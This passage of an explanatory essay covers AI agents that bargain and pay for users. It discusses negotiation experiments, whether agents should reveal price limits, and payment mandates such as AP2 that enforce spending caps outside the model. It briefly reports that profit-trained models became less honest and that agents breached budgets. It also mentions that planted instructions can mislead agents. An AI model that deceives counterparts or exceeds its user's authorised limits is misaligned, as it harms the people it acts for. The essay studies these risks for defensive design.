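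This is a poor reason to tell a car dealer the user's budget. In the experiment, both sides made offers at the same time and traded at the midpoint, which rewards extreme offers. The sellers were also ordinary models with simple prompts. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its profit, it got better deals and became less honest. A dealer has a strong incentive to train its model the same way. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes a transcript in which a trained seller answered the highest of three bids, $10.45, with the full list price of $34.99. That buyer's hidden limit was $38.37.

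The most recent evidence shows that secrecy also has a disadvantage. In November, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models that knew either both sides' limits or only whether a mutually beneficial price existed. With four messages allowed, revealing the limits raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70 to 93 percent, but the gains were divided much less evenly.

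Making the first offer was then a large advantage. With two messages allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers who went first got 69 percent of the gain when the limits were private and 97 percent when they were known. Sellers who went second got almost nothing when the limits were known. Longer talks made the split more even for most models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but Grok 4.7 sellers who went first still got 99 percent after as many as six messages.

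A failed negotiation does little harm when 59 other copies of the car are for sale, so the agent can safely keep its limit private. The choice is harder when the agent is negotiating for the only bungalow. Erdogan and colleagues' results suggest a compromise, in which a neutral service receives both limits and reports only whether they overlap. The agents would then know whether a deal is possible, but not how far they could push each other.

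Slow bargaining can also lose value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents on supply contracts. About 99 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, and the deals captured about 95 percent of the possible value, but only about two-thirds was left after accounting for delay. A home buyer's agent that trades offers for a week to save $1,000 risks losing the house to another bidder.

### What a payment mandate can enforce

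The budget breaches happened because the only barrier was an instruction to a language model. Payment systems can enforce the limit outside the model. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. Under AP2, the user signs a digital document called a mandate, and other companies check it before the payment goes through.

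AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use mandates. If the user is present, they approve the finished order and its price. If they aren't, they sign limits in advance, and the agent can complete any order that stays within them. The merchant checks the limits on what the agent buys, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the limits on payment. Both must run these checks with deterministic code, even if they use AI elsewhere.

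AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits a user can set: a maximum price, a total budget for repeated purchases, a range of dates, and lists of permitted sellers, payment methods and items. The designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions that mislead an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A mandate limits how much a deceived agent can spend and where, but it doesn't make the agent choose well.

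This check enforces parts of the combined objective. A user could let the agent spend up to $22,000 on one of three specific cars and require approval of the final order. If a dealer talked the agent into paying $24,000, the purchase would fail the check.

However, unlike B, the price cap doesn't limit how much the user could lose. A house can cost exactly what the user authorized and still need $130,000 of work. The basic insurance policy would pass any cap above $1,560, but it leaves $80,000 uncovered. A mandate also has no standard way to require the agent to compare all 60 cars.

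In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to enforce, but "close to the main stage" isn't one of the standard limits, so somebody would have to turn it into a list of acceptable seats. A list of acceptable homes would be harder to write, because the agent has to find and assess each home before it can go on the list.

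A mandate could also reveal the user's limit. AP2 sends the price cap to the merchant's payment processor, and a merchant may act as its own processor. By then the merchant has signed the order at a fixed price, so it can't use the cap to raise that price, but the cap could affect the next one. Under AP2, agents should disclose only what a check requires. Setting the cap at the agreed price after bargaining would avoid the problem.

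Card companies offer similar controls. Mastercard's new agent card lets users cap spending, restrict retailers or require approval, according to Sataua (2026) in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*. Mastercard also keeps a record of what the user authorized. When Sataua asked who pays if an agent buys something outside its instructions, Mastercard pointed to that record but did not say who would pay.

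Like ChatGPT Wallet, these controls mostly cover the smaller payments in a home, car or insurance purchase. AP2's first version supports payment methods such as credit and debit cards, and bank transfers are planned.

Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2 if they define exactly how to check them. A rule that the car must be returnable for three days should be feasible, because the merchant can put its return policy in the signed order. A rule that the car must have passed an inspection would need a signed report from the mechanic. A merchant has no way to check whether the car is the best one for this user, because that depends on the agent's estimates and on preferences the user may never have stated.
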